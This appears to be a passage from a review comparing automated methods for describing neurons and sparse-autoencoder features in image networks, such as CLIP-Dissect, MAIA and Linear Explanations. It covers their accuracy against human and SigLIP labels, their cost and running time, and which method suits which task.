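Oikarinen and colleagues ran the most careful comparison with people. They wanted to measure the correlation between a unit's activation on an image and whether the image contains the thing described, across the whole ImageNet validation set. Paying three people to label every image would have cost about $600 per description, so they used a sample.

A purely random sample would often contain no examples of a rare concept. The sampling method instead favoured images that activated the unit strongly and that SigLIP rated as likely to show the concept, then gave these images less weight in the calculation to correct for picking them more often. This achieved the same accuracy as random sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. Raters saw 15 images at a time and selected the ones that contained, for example, a ground beetle. Testing a description on 90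 images, with two raters for each image, cost $0.72.

The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 1% of images show a ground beetle and both raters say that an image does, the probability that they are right is

0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

Oikarinen and colleagues used this probability as the image's label instead of a plain yes. They also tried replacing the 1% with SigLIP's estimate for the image. If SigLIP gives 50%, two yes votes raise the probability to 98%. That version is more accurate on average, but its results depend on SigLIP's estimates, and one of the methods, Linear Explanations, also uses SigLIP to choose its labels. The "people" columns below therefore use the fixed 1%.

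| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | not tested | 0.019 | not tested |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |

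The scores in the SigLIP columns are based only on labels from SigLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues used those scores to choose the five methods for the human study, and MILAN's scores were too low to qualify. The human study covered 100 units in a late layer of each network.

Linear Explanations comes first in all four columns, even when limited to a single concept from a list. Its lead is less certain in the human study, where it beats CLIP-Dissect by 0.028 on both networks, which is less than two standard errors on either. Oikarinen and colleagues think it does well because it is the only one of the five methods that fits its label to the whole range of a unit's activations.

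More surprisingly, MAIA scored no better than methods that run no experiments. MAIA is an agent, a multimodal language model that can view the top images, generate or edit pictures and measure how the unit responds before it writes a description. These experiments should expose a property that the top images share by accident. Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA with GPT-4o, which at first produced no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet units and 20 of the 100 transformer units. They also tried three open models with 7 to 19 billion parameters, but these couldn't write working code or keep track of the images.

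They attribute the weak results of MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect to both methods' reliance on strongly activating images, which leads to descriptions that are too specific. They also found that the quality varied more from unit to unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead criticized Describe-and-Dissect's labels as too broad. Both criticisms could be right, but about different units.

### Why the rankings disagree

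The disagreement is clearest for CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect on the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The ratings cover four layers, while the other tests cover only the last of those four.

| Test | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating against top images, Bai and colleagues | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| AUC on generated pictures, Zaigrajew and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Correlation using SigLIP, Zaigrajew and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.066 |
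| Correlation using SigLIP, Oikarinen and colleagues | 0.190 | 0.153 |
| Correlation using people's labels, Oikarinen and colleagues | 0.150 | 0.158 |

The methods rank in opposite orders in the two SigLIP rows, and CLIP-Dissect's score is almost six times higher in one row than in the other. The rows should agree, because both use the same measure, layer and SigLIP model.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 units and ran Describe-and-Dissect with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Oikarinen and colleagues tested all 2,048 units and used Llama 3.1. Zaigrajew and colleagues also seem to have used SigLIP's raw similarity between label and image, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues used the probability that the image shows the concept. The probability is close to zero for nearly all irrelevant images, but the raw similarity still varies among them, which adds noise. This could explain why one set of scores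 is so much lower, though not necessarily why the order changed.

There is no good reason to expect Describe-and-Dissect to describe late ResNet-50 units better than CLIP-Dissect does. The evidence against MILAN is stronger, since it finished last or close to last in every comparison that included it.

### One prompt or two steps

Liao and colleagues compared their two-step pipeline with a single vision-language model given all the exemplars at once. The two-step pipeline used Qwen3-30B to find the common theme, and the one-step version used Qwen3-VL-30B, which is about the same size.

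The two-step version described more features than the one-step version at all four layers tested. At layer 5, the rates were 98.8% and 66.4%. Excluding features that got only a text description lowers the two-step rate at layer 5 to about 94%, but there is no matching figure for the one-step version.

These rates don't measure correctness. Even if all the one-step descriptions were right, the two-step version would produce more correct ones if more than 67% of its descriptions were right. It could also produce many more wrong ones. The extra descriptions are probably worth having for someone searching for every feature related to dogs, but someone who plans to delete features based on their descriptions may prefer a model that declines more often.

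The prompts may explain some of the gap. Liao and colleagues don't print the one-step prompt, so it's unclear whether that model was also allowed to ignore a couple of exemplars that didn't fit.

Bai and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they replaced both BLIP and GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o. They give examples but no scores. The labels were similar in many of the examples, and they thought the original pair did better when BLIP wrote the better captions. Their exemplars were whole images and crops, which are easier to recognise than the masked fragments that Liao and colleagues used, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

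None of these comparisons uses a vision-language model released in 2026. Even in their 2026 study of LINE, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran Describe-and-Dissect with GPT-3.5 Turbo to match the original. Newer models would probably help the one-step approach most, because it relies on a single model to recognise fragments and compare them. The 66.4% is therefore a poor predictor of a current model's performance, and repeating the test on a few hundred features would be quick.

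### Time and money

Oikarinen and colleagues timed the methods on a layer with 2,048 units, using one RTX 6000 Ada graphics card. An SAE with 2¹⁷ features has 64 times as many units, so the last column multiplies their times by 64:

| Method | 2,048 units | 2¹⁷ features |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| MILAN, INVERT or Linear Explanations | 1 hour | 2.7 days |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 55 hours | 147 days |
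| MAIA | 255 hours | 680 days |

The estimates for the faster methods are probably too high, because they may spend much of their time running the probe images through the network, which only has to happen once. The work can also be split across graphics cards. With 100 of them, Describe-and-Dissect would take about a day and a half.

Bai and colleagues report that Describe-and-Dissect takes 38.8 seconds per unit on an older card, the Tesla V100, whereas the 55 hours in the table work out at 97 seconds per unit. Even at the faster speed, 2¹⁷ features would take 59 days. Bai and colleagues' time may be shorter because they sent their prompts to OpenAI, while Oikarinen and colleagues ran the language model themselves. Bai and colleagues also say that they hadn't optimised their code for speed.

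MAIA also requires paying for GPT-4o. Describing 100 units cost about $65 for the ResNet-50 and $116 for the transformer, including the repeated runs. At those rates, describing 2¹⁷ features would cost between $85,000 and $152,000, several times the roughly $31,000 that three human descriptions of every feature would cost.

Generating pictures takes up much of the time in methods that test their own labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that it accounts for 88% of LINE's computing time. LINE scores ten starting labels and then up to eleven proposals, with five pictures for each, so it needs up to 105 pictures per unit. Describe-and-Dissect needs 50 per unit, or 6.6 million for 2¹⁷ features. Skipping Describe-and-Dissect's selection step avoids generating any pictures and lowered people's ratings by only 0.13 points out of 5.

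### Which method for which job

CLIP-Dissect takes minutes, so it is a sensible start for an overview of a late layer in an image classifier. Linear Explanations takes longer but has the best scores on real photographs. It can also return several weighted concepts, which suits units that respond to more than one concept. In Oikarinen and colleagues' SigLIP test on the ResNet-50, the version that learns from class labels scored 0.179 with one concept and 0.292 with an average of 4.4 concepts. Both methods need a concept list that contains the right word.

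Free-text descriptions are more useful in early and middle layers, where single words often can't express what the units respond to. Describe-and-Dissect has the best ratings for these layers, but only from people who judged the top-activating images. In *CoSy*'s tests on earlier layers of a ResNet-18, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT still did well, while MILAN was close to chance. It is worth describing about 50 units both with and without crops, because there is disagreement about whether cropping helps.

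For an SAE with more than 100,000 features, the best method seems to be captioning the exemplars and summarising the captions, using small models and no generated pictures. None of the comparisons on all images included SAE features, but Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model methods to do better on these features than on neurons, because the top images reveal more about a feature that has only one meaning. The descriptions can then be searched for the few hundred features that deserve closer study.

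LINE suits that closer study. It keeps every label it tried, along with the pictures and the unit's activation on them, so a person can see what the unit did and didn't respond to. It won't work well on medical scans or satellite images unless the generator can draw them. An agent like MAIA may become the better option with a stronger model, but its scores with GPT-4o don't justify the price. MILAN is hard to recommend for new work, unless someone needs descriptions they can compare with those in older studies.

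Because the rankings change with the network and the test, a small trial is worth running before describing a whole model. Having people check 100 descriptions the way Oikarinen and colleagues did costs $72 per method. The SigLIP version is nearly free once the images are encoded, which takes about 20 minutes.
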